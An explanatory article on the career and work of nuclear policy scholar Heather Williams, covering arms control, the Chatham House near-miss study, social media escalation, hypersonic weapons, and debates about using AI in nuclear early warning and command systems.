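# Heather Williams: career and work on nuclear weapons, arms control and emerging technology

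## Who is Heather Williams, and how did she come to nuclear policy?

Heather Williams is an American scholar of nuclear weapons policy. Since May 2022 she has directed the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where she is also a senior fellow. She writes about arms control, deterrence between nuclear-armed states, and how new technologies such as artificial intelligence may affect both. According to her CSIS staff profile, *Heather Williams*, she sits on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Affairs and has served on the US Defense Science Board and the State Department's International Security Advisory Board. A RAND Corporation researcher of the same name, who works on Iran and terrorism, is a different person.

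### The ideas behind the work

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing potential attackers that the response would do them more harm than the attack could do them good. A nuclear-armed state practises extended deterrence when it promises to defend its allies as well, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States makes that promise to its NATO partners and to allies in Asia.

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Crisis stability is the part that concerns a confrontation already under way. If each of two rivals fears that the other could destroy its missiles on the ground, both have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. That pressure grows as they have less time to decide.

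Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons or military behaviour that are meant to reduce the risk or the damage of war, and it need not involve disarmament. In *Russia Still Needs Arms Control* (2016), Williams used the scholar Hedley Bull's definition of it as restraint that states exercise internationally on their armaments policy. She added that an agreement can lower risk without cutting any warheads, because each side learns more about what the other has. She also cited the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 named strategic stability as the objective of arms control. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of superpower arms control at the end of the Cold War, argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations kept Schelling and Halperin's rhetoric but changed its substance in order to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour.

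Two treaties come up often in her work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, covers disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 delivery vehicles and 800 launchers, and let each check the other's compliance. It was the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic forces, and it expired in February 2026.

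Williams treats deterrence and arms control as complementary. In Fletcher Security Review's *Interview with Dr. Heather Williams*, from her years as a lecturer, she said that reducing the risk of nuclear use takes both a strong deterrent and a willingness to talk, in a balance she then put at about 90 to 10. She did not expect disarmament in her lifetime, but called it a worthy goal, provided that pursuing it did not undermine strategic stability, make conflict more likely or weaken America's commitment to its allies.

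### From Russian studies to the Pentagon

Williams came to nuclear policy through her interest in Russia. She studied international relations and Russian studies at Boston University, then earned a master's in security policy studies from George Washington University. In *Dr. Heather Williams* (Estes, 2016), an interview for the website Women in Foreign Policy, she said that Russia had always been the puzzle she was trying to solve, and that one graduate class on nuclear issues had hooked her. She was drawn to the psychology of the subject, since deterring or reassuring an adversary requires some idea of how that adversary thinks, and her love of Russian literature gave her a head start. She conceded that it is hard to measure how far the minds of individual leaders shape international politics, but thought it was worth trying.

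Her work at the Pentagon included a position with Analytic Services, Inc., in the Chemical and Biological Defense Program of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to a biographical note in *Too Close for Comfort* by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014). Her first Pentagon job included giving briefings, which by her own account she did badly until her bosses taught her to put the main point first. She became interested in arms control while working for the department. She wanted to know why the Russians said one thing and did another, and why the State Department responded as it did.

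In 2008 she joined the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an independent research centre with federal funding, to work on nuclear policy for the Department of Defense. According to the biographical note, she left in 2011, but European Leadership Network's *Heather Williams*, a profile from her King's years, says she has worked for IDA continuously since 2008 and lists her as an adjunct member of its research staff. She most likely gave up a regular post in 2011 and stayed on part-time.

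She told Estes that an official can choose the question, while an outside analyst mostly has to answer the one the sponsor brings, even when it looks like the wrong one, and has little room to say so. But the analyst can still give an answer the sponsor will not like, and she admired IDA for being willing to do that.

### A doctorate on trust

Williams did not want to become an academic and expected to spend her career in the Pentagon. But IDA told her it could not promote her without a PhD, even though her work was good. She decided to go to London, write a dissertation on a question she cared about and then come home.

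Williams chose King's College London for her doctorate on trust between the United States and Russia. She knew she had an American bias on the subject and wanted a supervisor outside the United States who would challenge it. She also wanted someone younger, whose thinking was not already fixed by the Cold War. She completed the doctorate in the Department of War Studies in December 2014.

Descriptions of the thesis give the same subject, the role of trust in US-Russian strategic arms control, but different periods. The note in Lewis and colleagues, written some months before she finished, puts the start at the end of the Cold War. Fletcher Security Review gives 1968 to 2010, from the opening of the NPT for signature to the signing of New START. She may have widened the study late on, or the earlier note may have been imprecise. Only these short descriptions are readily available, and none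 gives her definition of trust, her method or her findings.

Rivals need some trust even when their treaties provide for inspections because neither will take the other's word. Each government still has to decide to let the inspectors in, and to judge whether an odd reading means cheating or a clerical mistake. *The practices of strategic arms control negotiations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Birmingham, treats trust as something that both parties create through their conduct, and applies the idea to the SALT II treaty of 1979, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START. Williams's own account of trust may be quite different.

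Her published work closest to the doctorate is a 2016 article on Russia, which appeared about a year later, and trust plays a surprisingly small part in its argument. Russian-American relations were then at their worst since the Cold War. Washington accused Moscow of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow objected to American missile defences in Europe. Williams argued that Russia would still return to negotiations because it needed arms control more than the United States did. A treaty that fixed numerical parity with Washington supported the image of Russia as a great power, on which Vladimir Putin's leadership rested. It would also spare Russia an arms race it could not afford, at a time when its old missiles were reaching the end of their service lives faster than it could replace them. She pointed out that distrust had not stopped Russia from negotiating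 New START, even though it had resented the START II treaty of the 1990s and the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

By this argument, two governments with a shared interest can cooperate despite a good deal of mistrust. She therefore forecast that Russia would quite likely be more open to further arms control well before verification under New START ended. The treaty expired in February 2026, after its full possible term, without a successor. That counts against her forecast, and perhaps against her confidence in shared interest alone.

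### Chatham House and the near misses

Williams worked in London while she wrote the thesis. World Economic Forum's *Heather Williams* lists her as a research fellow at Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, from January 2013. There she led research on the NPT and on the Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Initiative, a diplomatic effort to shift discussion from military balances to what a nuclear explosion does to people. Norway hosted the initiative's first conference in March 2013, with 128 states, and Mexico hosted the second in early 2014, with 146.

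Williams wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, published in April 2014, there with Patricia Lewis, then the institute's research director for international security, Benoît Pelopidas of the University of Bristol and Sasan Aghlani. They also presented it to diplomats at an NPT preparatory meeting at the United Nations in New York, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*. Switzerland and Austria funded the project.

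The method defines risk as probability multiplied by consequence, so a very unlikely event can still carry a high risk if its consequences are bad enough. Lewis and colleagues did not put numbers into the formula, and said that analysts normally grade such a risk as low, medium or high. They looked instead for historical cases that might change a reader's sense of the probability. An episode qualified only if someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they attributed to calculated hedging rather than misperception.

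Thirteen varied cases remained, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02. In one, a Soviet submarine captain talked of firing a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer dissuaded him. The Americans were dropping practice depth charges, and the captain was out of contact with Moscow and unsure whether war had begun. In another, the British air force brought its bombers to a few minutes' readiness, but the report doesn't describe anyone coming close to ordering them to take off. In the Israeli case of 1973, the defence minister proposed preparations for a nuclear demonstration and the prime minister refused. This case fits the criterion awkwardly because it involved a deliberate choice, much like the hedging that ruled out Berlin.

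The case of Stanislav Petrov shows the reasoning most clearly. On the night of 25 September 1983 Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Protocol required him to pass the warning up at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

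It bothered him that five missiles were far too few for an American first strike according to Soviet doctrine, and that the system could not pick out the missiles' trails. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he wasn't certain, and waited another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflecting off American territory might have fooled the satellite.

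Lewis and colleagues credit the outcome to what they call prudent judgment, a practical sense of how much one does not know, which may include disobeying orders. But they also note that someone further up the chain might have reached Petrov's conclusion, and that a former Soviet general, Valery Yarynich, said frequent alarms of this kind reflected unreliable equipment. Frequent false alarms give a system more chances to go wrong, but people also learn from them to doubt what they see on the screen, and it is impossible to tell from this case which effect was stronger.

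The evidence is even thinner for Able Archer, the NATO exercise of November 1983 that rehearsed a nuclear attack. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert during it, and British defence intelligence later judged the Soviet reaction unprecedented. But a long-serving officer of the Soviet General Staff denied that anyone there had believed a strike was imminent. The report gives both views without deciding between them.

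The authors concluded from the thirteen cases that the probability of inadvertent nuclear use is above zero and higher than most people had assumed. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is difficult to test because nobody knows how many such episodes there have been or how many further steps each would have needed to end in a launch. The authors admitted that their list might be complete or might include only a small fraction of the cases. The count also depends on judgment. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) lists twelve.

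Their advice is better supported by the cases, since in several of them a few extra minutes let someone discover the mistake. They urged governments to take weapons off rapid alert, avoid large exercises when tension is high and bring more people into nuclear decisions. They also favoured no-first-use policies, under which a state would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. In a passage on crisis hotlines, they discuss trust, the subject of Williams's thesis. A hotline helps only if each side believes that the other wants to end the crisis, and if someone answers. The United States could not get through to China on their hotline in 1999 or 2001.

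Other scholars have read the same history far more calmly. Bruno Tertrais (2017), a French strategic analyst, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *"On the Brink"—Really?* and placed them between "not-so-close" and "very distant". He rejected the view that luck had prevented catastrophe and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. Gavin (2020), a historian, argued against nuclear alarmism in *How Dangerous?* and suggested that there had arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Nine of the thirteen Chatham House cases come after 1962, though "thermonuclear war" might not cover a war between India and Pakistan. Both pieces address nuclear alarm in general and are not replies to the Chatham House report.

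Despite what their titles imply, both camps hold that people behaved sensibly at the decisive moment. They disagree about whether to expect it again. Petrov's story is reassuring if his caution was typical of the people whom nuclear states put in such posts, but alarming if it depended on who happened to be on shift. One case cannot settle which is true, and thirteen cases picked because they looked dangerous are not much better evidence. Tertrais's larger sample is a fairer test of how officers usually behave, but every episode in it also ended without a nuclear explosion, so it cannot show how often such caution would fail.

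The report has four authors, so it is impossible to tell how much of its argument was Williams's own. She told Estes that she had had "fundamental political disagreements" with some of the people involved in her Chatham House project, including nuclear advocacy groups, but did not say what they were about. She still valued the arguments, and came away with great respect for the campaigners and convinced that talking to the other side is the best guard against unconscious bias. The fellowship also persuaded her that she could choose what kind of academic to be. She left Chatham House in January 2015, a month after completing her doctorate. She had planned to return to Washington but stayed in London and became a lecturer at King's.

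## What did she do at King's College London, MIT and Harvard?

Williams was on the staff of King's College London from 2015 to 2022, first as a lecturer and then as a senior lecturer, roughly an associate professor in American terms. She taught in the Defence Studies Department and did research in the university's Centre for Science and Security Studies. She spent the last two academic years of that period at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in 2020–21, and Harvard, in 2021–22.

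### Between two camps

She taught arms control, deterrence and disarmament. By early 2018 she was helping to run the master's programme in arms control and international security, according to *Heather Williams discusses the impact of emerging technologies on nuclear escalation*, the Oxford Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' write-up of a talk she gave there. She was promoted late in her time at King's. The university still called her a lecturer in September 2020, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that published an article of hers in December 2021, lists her as a senior lecturer.

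She also took part in arms control talks with Russian specialists. Some were "Track 2" meetings, which bring together experts from outside government, and others were "Track 1.5", where officials join them. She told Fletcher Security Review that disputes over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) had dominated two years of these meetings, and that both sides tended to "shame and blame". She still found the meetings useful for uncovering misunderstandings, and hoped the younger participants would stay in touch for decades.

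In an interview with WIIS UK, a network for women in international security, Williams complained that people in her field end up in a "deterrence camp" or a "disarmament camp", and that policymakers treat outside experts as friends or foes. She was then running a project, funded by the MacArthur Foundation, to get the two camps talking to each other, and admitted that it was proving difficult.

### Adviser and witness to the House of Lords

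In 2018–19 Williams was specialist adviser to the House of Lords International Relations Committee for its inquiry into "Rising nuclear risk, disarmament and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty". She supplied expertise, but the committee's members drew the conclusions. As the title suggests, they thought the risk was growing. Their report also covered emerging technologies and the increasing complexity of nuclear risks.

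She returned as a witness on 26 February 2020, when the renamed Select Committee on International Relations and Defence held a hearing on *The 2020 Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty Review Conference*. Asked to assess the state of global nuclear politics, she called it "anxious" and gave three reasons. Crises between India and Pakistan in 2019 and between the United States and Iran in January 2020 had shown how easily nuclear-armed states might misunderstand each other or escalate. It was uncertain whether the NPT could still do its job, which included restraining Iran and dealing with the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. And arms control was breaking down, since the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal and the INF Treaty and had not decided whether to extend New START.

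Lord Hannay, a committee member, said that the view that risk had increased was widely shared around the table, and asked why the P5 governments denied it. Williams shared his "concern and confusion" but would not guess at their motives. She preferred to discuss how complex the risks were rather than whether they were rising or falling, because she thought this was more constructive. Later in the session she described a range of views, from those who think only eliminating nuclear weapons can remove the risk of their use to those who think deterrence works by manipulating risk, so that a state might do well to keep its adversaries guessing. She endorsed neither view, and suspected that governments would direct their efforts somewhere near the middle.

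Williams wanted the United States to extend New START immediately and urged British ministers to press the Trump administration to do so. She saw no incentive for China to join a treaty, though Washington wanted it to. She warned that a second Trump term would mean preparing for "a world without arms control as we know it". Joe Biden won the election that November, and his administration extended the treaty for five years in February 2021.

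She correctly expected the NPT review conference to end without an agreed final document, and said most of her colleagues were approaching it "with dread". The pandemic delayed the conference until August 2022. She wrongly told the committee that the P5 would not agree to reaffirm the original wording of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their leaders did so in January 2022.

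She had observed the P5 closely. King's and the European Leadership Network had organised events for outside experts around the group's recent meetings in London, where the American and Chinese ambassadors clashed in public. Russian and Chinese officials seemed uncomfortable with some of this outside involvement but were "quite forthcoming" in closed sessions. That experience helps explain her enthusiasm for Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), an informal American-led dialogue. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states had attended its first two meetings, including some outside the NPT. Harvard's Belfer Center lists her as one of CEND's five non-governmental facilitators, so she was not a neutral observer of it.

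### Disarmament and the ban treaty

Williams also told the committee that the P5 were handling the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons badly. The 2017 treaty, often called the ban treaty, outlaws possessing nuclear weapons or threatening to use them, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It grew out of the humanitarian conferences she had studied at Chatham House. She worried about its effect on the NPT, but thought vilifying the ban treaty's members would be counterproductive. "It is not going away," she said, and she wanted Britain to take a lead in working out how to live with it. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, within weeks of the date she had predicted.

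She sees disarmament as a worthy but distant goal, which puts her between the camps. She told Fletcher Security Review that states keep nuclear weapons, or rely on an ally's, because they think their security depends on it, and that Russia's aggression in Ukraine and its new missiles had confirmed that belief for many Europeans. But she thought disarmament was still possible, because a change of leaders, a close call or the passage of time could make governments more willing to negotiate.

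Her fullest treatment of the ban treaty came after she had left King's. In *On Theories of Change* (2026), a monograph for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, she describes the dispute over the treaty as one between two theories of how disarmament could happen. American governments of both parties have favoured a step-by-step approach, in which countries reduce their arsenals as international security improves. The treaty's supporters want to start by weakening the legitimacy of nuclear weapons. They aim to change how people talk about the weapons and attach a legal and moral stigma to owning them, until the prohibition becomes part of customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

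Williams criticizes the second theory in present conditions. She calls the treaty's targeting of democracies "tone-deaf" when authoritarian states are working together. But more than 70 countries have joined the treaty, and she argues that the United States would endanger its extended deterrence and the wider nuclear order by ignoring them. She wants the United States to do more to reduce nuclear risks, and the treaty's supporters to hold states to their existing obligations.

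Her case for cooperation assumes that both sides want disarmament and disagree only about how and when to achieve it. That seems generous. She told the Lords about people who value risk as a tool of deterrence, and they may not want disarmament at all. A supporter of the ban could reasonably take "step by step" as a polite refusal to disarm.

In the monograph, Williams also disputes the common claim that the nuclear-armed states coordinated a boycott of the three humanitarian conferences and the treaty negotiations. Most accounts of the treaty come from its supporters, but she drew on interviews with American officials and on her own attendance at the conferences. The United States did send a delegation to the third conference, in Vienna in December 2014, though it stayed away from the negotiations in 2017. Her interviews fill a gap, but officials have an obvious interest in denying that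 they organised a boycott, so their word would need support from documents of the time.

### "Stop tweeting"

While at King's, Williams also studied how leaders talk about nuclear weapons. In *Tweet by Tweet* (2017), she described how she and Jeffrey Michaels had catalogued almost everything Donald Trump had said about them in thirty years, in sources from *Playboy* to presidential debates. In 1984, Trump had spoken of a "fantasy" of becoming an arms control negotiator.

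By then Trump was president and a prolific user of Twitter, now called X. In a 2018 novel by Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, Kim Jong Un mistakes one of Trump's tweets for a declaration of war and launches nuclear missiles at the United States. Williams led a King's project to examine whether something like that could really happen. The US Department of Defense and the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave it $175,000, according to King's College London's *Twitter Escalation*. The team studied recent crises and ran simulated ones. In the first simulation, in May 2019, three groups of master's students worked through a crisis with expert facilitators. The team used the results to design a second, a year later.

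In *Escalation by Tweet* (2020), Williams and Drew looked at crises from 2018 to 2020, some of which involved nuclear-armed states. They found that officials' tweets can lower the danger of misperception by giving foreign governments a better idea of how Washington is thinking, but can also spread confusion in a crisis and give an adversary reasons to escalate. They called this a paradox. Strategists traditionally picture escalation as a ladder that two sides climb. Williams and Drew thought it had come to resemble a complex web, with social media adding several new paths.

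The early findings were fairly reassuring. CSIS's *Mean Tweets*, a summary of a presentation on the research, describes most tweets as "cheap talk", meaning words that carry no penalty for the sender and so prove little. Readers usually interpreted them to fit what they already believed. Williams had told Fletcher Security Review that she did not think a tweet could start a war, though in a volatile enough situation people would probably misread signals of every kind. She also saw the opposite danger, that if a government ever did use Twitter to send a serious signal, the other side would probably take it for bluster.

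Williams and Drew concluded that the United States was more vulnerable than its rivals to disinformation on Twitter. They wanted American agencies to agree on a plan before a crisis and build resilience to false information. During a crisis, they said, leaders should stay off Twitter and rely on coordinated messages. Their tweet-length summary ended with the words "stop tweeting". The report happened to come out on the day of a major Twitter hack, as Axios' *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020) pointed out.

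This is strong advice to base on evidence that tweets seldom matter, and a leader who stays silent gives up the benefit that forms the other half of the paradox. The best defence of the advice is the reasoning about unlikely disasters in *Too Close for Comfort*. Simulations with master's students may show how a message causes confusion, but they provide little evidence of how unlikely a disaster is, because a president has intelligence agencies, a hotline and far more to lose.

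Williams later returned to the subject with the strategist Lawrence Freedman. They asked whether social media had changed strategy as much as people supposed, and studied state information campaigns during the 2019 Kashmir crisis, the American–Iranian confrontation after Qasem Soleimani's killing in 2020 and the war in Ukraine, as well as China's messaging about COVID-19.

### Trading unlike weapons

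Cold War arms control mostly traded limits on similar weapons, and New START still set the same ceilings for the United States and Russia. In *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019), Williams asked what could replace equal ceilings when rivals do not have, or want, the same weapons.

Williams explained in her Oxford talk that Western governments have usually judged strategic stability by nuclear forces alone, while Russia and China also include conventional forces. The announcement of the talk, the Oxford Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' *From ICBMs to Instagram*, adds defensive systems and information operations to their list. A balance that seems fair to the United States may therefore seem unequal to Russia or China. New technologies make this worse because a country that is behind in one kind of force may use them to compensate,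 and then has little reason to accept an equal limit on them.

Williams argued that if the aim of arms control is stability, the two sides need not make the same concessions, so long as each gives up something that worries the other. *Arms Control*, King's College London's description of the research programme she worked on, describes exchanges across "domains", such as nuclear, cyber and space. To take an invented example, Russia might limit a new missile in return for limits on the American defences it is meant to get past. Williams did not expect such bargains to be treaties, because she thought the US Senate was unlikely to ratify another.

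She tested the idea on hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket lifts and releases the vehicle, which then glides through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles go much faster but follow a predictable arc through space, whereas a glider can manoeuvre, which makes it hard to intercept and its target hard to guess. UNIDIR's *Hypersonic Weapons*, a United Nations study from February 2019, described a clear arms race emerging, driven partly by rivals' programmes and partly by missile defences. The United States said its gliders would carry conventional warheads, but China and Russia had made no such statement.

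Grauer (2020) summarises her reasoning in *Article Review 137*, a review of the journal issue in which the article appeared. Williams thought that merely possessing gliders was unlikely to tempt anyone to strike first in a crisis, provided that existing agreements did not leave one party especially vulnerable. She then worked out several scenarios in which the states developing gliders could agree on limits. She favoured agreements built on "dynamism, equilibrium, and equanimity", because static, flat limits would not address the political reasons states want the weapons. Dynamism presumably means terms that can change as the technology does, and equilibrium an overall balance rather than equal numbers, but the meaning of equanimity is less clear.

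Grauer, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, praised the essays in the issue but found a gap that affects Williams's. Her definition of stability covers peacetime and crises but omits the pressure to escalate once fighting has begun. A treaty might prevent an arms race in gliders and a first strike with them but leave them dangerous during a war. Grauer also pointed out that states would use new technologies together, while the contributors tended to examine them one at a time. A glider attack that followed a cyberattack on warning systems could be much more alarming than either alone.

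Carrie Lee, then at the US Army War College, challenged Williams more directly. In *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, an article for the *Texas National Security Review*, Lee (2022) complained that analysts were proposing remedies before establishing what problem hypersonic weapons pose. She cited Williams's article as an example of the assumption that any agreement would be a step towards solving that problem.

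Lee thought the danger depended on a weapon's range. Short- and medium-range weapons worried her most, because they could knock out an opponent's air defences with almost no warning and so help an aggressor seize territory quickly. They could also leave leaders guessing about the target and the warhead. She gave the example of an American strike on a terrorist in northern Pakistan. Three nuclear powers would detect the missile, and none could tell where it was going or whether it was nuclear. Long-range gliders such as Russia's Avangard might even be stabilising, since they assure Moscow that it could retaliate despite American missile defences.

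Limits on numbers would therefore achieve little. Lee expected no country to buy very many hypersonic weapons, because each American army missile costs an estimated $106 million, against little more than $1 million for a cruise missile, and an attacker would need only a few. She preferred strict limits on short-range hypersonic weapons and none on longer-range ones. A treaty that covered only long-range systems could make matters worse.

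The criticism is only partly fair to Williams. She did ask how gliders would affect stability and, by Grauer's account, concluded that the main danger was an arms race. She also distrusted flat numerical limits. Lee even mentions a possible new treaty against missile defences to reduce the demand for long-range gliders, which is close to the kind of exchange Williams had in mind. Their real disagreement is over crises. Williams thought that merely possessing gliders would add little to the temptation to shoot first, while Lee thought that shorter warning times and ambiguous warheads would add a good deal. Lee's argument here is more detailed, because she separates the weapons by range and traces how each kind might cause trouble, but it too is a deduction, with no actual crisis to check it against.

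Later writers still disagree. In *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024) considered alarm misplaced but thought gliders could cause unintended escalation in new ways. They proposed arms control measures for Europe and the Atlantic region. A later article in War on the Rocks sided with Lee against such efforts, arguing that they would constrain an expensive niche weapon that no one is likely to use in large numbers.

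### MIT and Harvard

Williams took the idea to MIT in 2020 on a ten-month Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship in the Security Studies Program. According to King's College London's *DSD academic joins the next generation of thought leaders in nuclear security* (2020), she planned to study how arms control could cover emerging technologies such as gliders and artificial intelligence, using both historical cases and current problems. She had just published *Remaining relevant* (2020), a report on the NPT and new technology.

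In 2021 she moved to Harvard's Belfer Center as a research fellow with the International Security Program and the Project on Managing the Atom, which works on nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. The centre lists her research there as arms control and strategic stability. In an article for the Lowy Institute that December, she argued that crisis stability should be a priority in US-China relations, and that arms control with China would look very different from arms control with Russia. She remained an associate of the Harvard project after moving to CSIS.

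## What has she argued about AI and other new technologies in nuclear policy?

Williams argues that artificial intelligence could make nuclear war less likely by giving leaders better information and more time in a crisis, as long as people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. She made this case during her MIT fellowship in "The Unavoidable Technology: How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Nuclear Stability", a March 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly* co-written with Jessica Cox, NATO's director of nuclear policy.

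Most writers on the subject are more pessimistic. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports a chatbot search that found several hundred works published since 2022, most of which took a negative view of AI in nuclear weapons systems. The count is only a rough guide because it left out American military opinion and the use of AI in arms control, where one might expect more enthusiasm.

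### Better warning and more time

In *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise the uses of AI that Cox and Williams favour. AI could make early warning systems less likely to report a false attack or miss a real one. It could search for weaknesses in a country's own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. It could also help leaders weigh their decisions, and help inspectors verify arms control agreements by picking out nuclear facilities in satellite images.

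Cox and Williams argue that AI should not choose targets or decide to fire. "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making," they write, because accountable people must make the moral judgment when the consequences are so serious. Specialists call this keeping a human in the loop.

Williams had described how AI might give leaders more time in her August 2020 report on the NPT. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data rather than following programmed rules, could pick out what matters in the enormous amount of material that intelligence agencies collect, spot anomalies and predict how an adversary would respond to a given action. That could make a government less likely to misread its rival. But she also quoted a warning from anti-nuclear campaigners that machine learning could speed up war and leave leaders less time, and concluded that the effect depends on how governments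 apply the technology.

Stanislav Petrov's false satellite warning in September 1983 shows how her argument might work in practice. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and every minute officers take to interpret the data leaves leaders less time to decide. If Petrov had had software that compared the signal with thousands of earlier readings, it might have detected at once that no missile trails were visible and rated the warning as doubtful. His superiors would then have had a reason besides his hunch to wait. In a real attack, the same software might have confirmed the launch quickly and given them more time to decide.

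The software's help would have been limited, because only time could show for certain whether any missiles were coming, and software could not have shortened the wait. The satellite system was also new, so the software might have had few false alarms to learn from.

A second episode from 1983 is more awkward for Williams. Soviet intelligence already had a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, and its biased results contributed to the scare over NATO's Able Archer exercise. VRYAN was primitive and the extent of the scare is disputed, but the program was an early attempt at the kind of prediction Williams recommended in 2020, and it seems to have made misperception worse.

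### The case against

James Johnson made the opposing case in the same journal a year before Cox and Williams, in "Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare: A Perfect Storm of Instability?" He feared that machines would act so fast that a conflict could escalate before anyone could step in, and that software would reproduce its makers' biases.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a 2025 Arms Control Association article, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning but doubts that governments can confine it to the safer tasks. The air force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and a vast number of other networks and sensors feed into them or could. Shanahan expects AI to spread over the next decade through conventional and intelligence systems, where one failure could compound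 another.

The writers disagree partly because they have different uses of AI in mind. Johnson, who fears war at machine speed, is mainly worried about systems that act, and Cox and Williams want people to keep control of nuclear action. They could therefore accept most of his argument and still support using AI to improve early warning. Shanahan's objection is harder to answer, because a person at the end of a long chain of automated systems may be unable to tell which of them has gone wrong.

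Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether people would keep questioning a system that is usually right. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a 2026 Arms Control Association article, Daryl Kimball warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. Kimball also worries that commanders will choose from the options an algorithm has drawn up and overlook more creative ones.

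Another question is whether more information calms a crisis. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, an earlier CSIS study of surveillance technology, Hersman, Younis and colleagues point out that strategists assumed it did for most of the nuclear age. But the new tools often work by entering an adversary's territory or computer networks, so the study lists provocation among the ways they could cause escalation. A rival that discovers the intrusion may mistake it for the start of an attack. Williams's argument needs an answer to this, since collecting the data that AI would analyse could involve such intrusions.

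There is very little evidence for either side. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the ways people fear AI could lead to disaster, including accidents and miscalculation by machines. Horowitz thinks these arguments rest on strong negative assumptions, and that leaders who know the risks of AI might become more cautious about where they use it. Optimists also make assumptions, mainly that governments will install the technology carefully. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tries to provide some data by observing the choices leading AI models make in simulated nuclear crises. But this tests what would happen if the models made the decisions, the use that Cox and Williams rule out.

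Williams moderated a debate on the subject at CSIS on 24 January 2025 and took neither side. According to the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3. Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence specialist, spoke for it, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) spoke against it.

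Mineiro wanted AI almost everywhere in NC3 except in authorising a launch. She said it already helped process signals from missile-warning sensors, and that computers should crunch the data so that people had longer to think. Scharre replied that people can be in the loop without being in control. In 2003, American crews nominally in charge of the highly automated Patriot air defence system let it shoot down two friendly aircraft because they did not understand what it was doing. He added that an AI system cannot train on data from nuclear wars, because nuclear-armed states have never fought one against each other, so it might seem reliable in peacetime and fail in a crisis.

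Scharre also said that AI does not understand context, such as the small number of missiles that made Petrov suspicious. That objection is weaker now, because current models can reason about such things. But the lack of data will remain a problem even as models improve, because no one can test a warning system in a real nuclear crisis before relying on it.

The debate format made Mineiro and Scharre sound further apart than they were, and Mineiro admitted to exaggerating a little. A year earlier, Scharre and Michael Depp had written that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning if governments implemented it properly. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) reproduces that argument. By the end of the debate, Scharre had endorsed software that finds mobile missile launchers in images, though he still thought it would be "a terrible application" to have AI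 predict a surprise attack. Mineiro had agreed that AI becomes less suitable as the decision to fire gets closer.

Williams's 2020 report treats detection and prediction as benefits of the same technology, but the case for detection is much stronger. Developers can train a program to detect launchers using many examples, and analysts can check its results. There are few comparable cases for training a program to predict a hostile government's next move, and users may not find out that a prediction was wrong until they have acted on it.

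### Technologies that distort

In May 2021, Williams and Marina Favaro sent written evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into technology and foreign policy. They reported the results of a survey from Favaro's study *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, which examined how new technologies might destabilise a crisis between Britain and another nuclear-armed state over the following ten years (Favaro and Williams 2021).

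In the survey, 61 experts scored ten technologies, including hypersonic missiles, swarms of robots and AI for surveillance. They rated each technology's likely effects in a crisis, such as how far it would help a disarming first strike or spread false information, and the obstacles to developing it, from cost to law and ethics. The technologies fell into four groups, labelled "distort", "compress", "thwart" and "illuminate".

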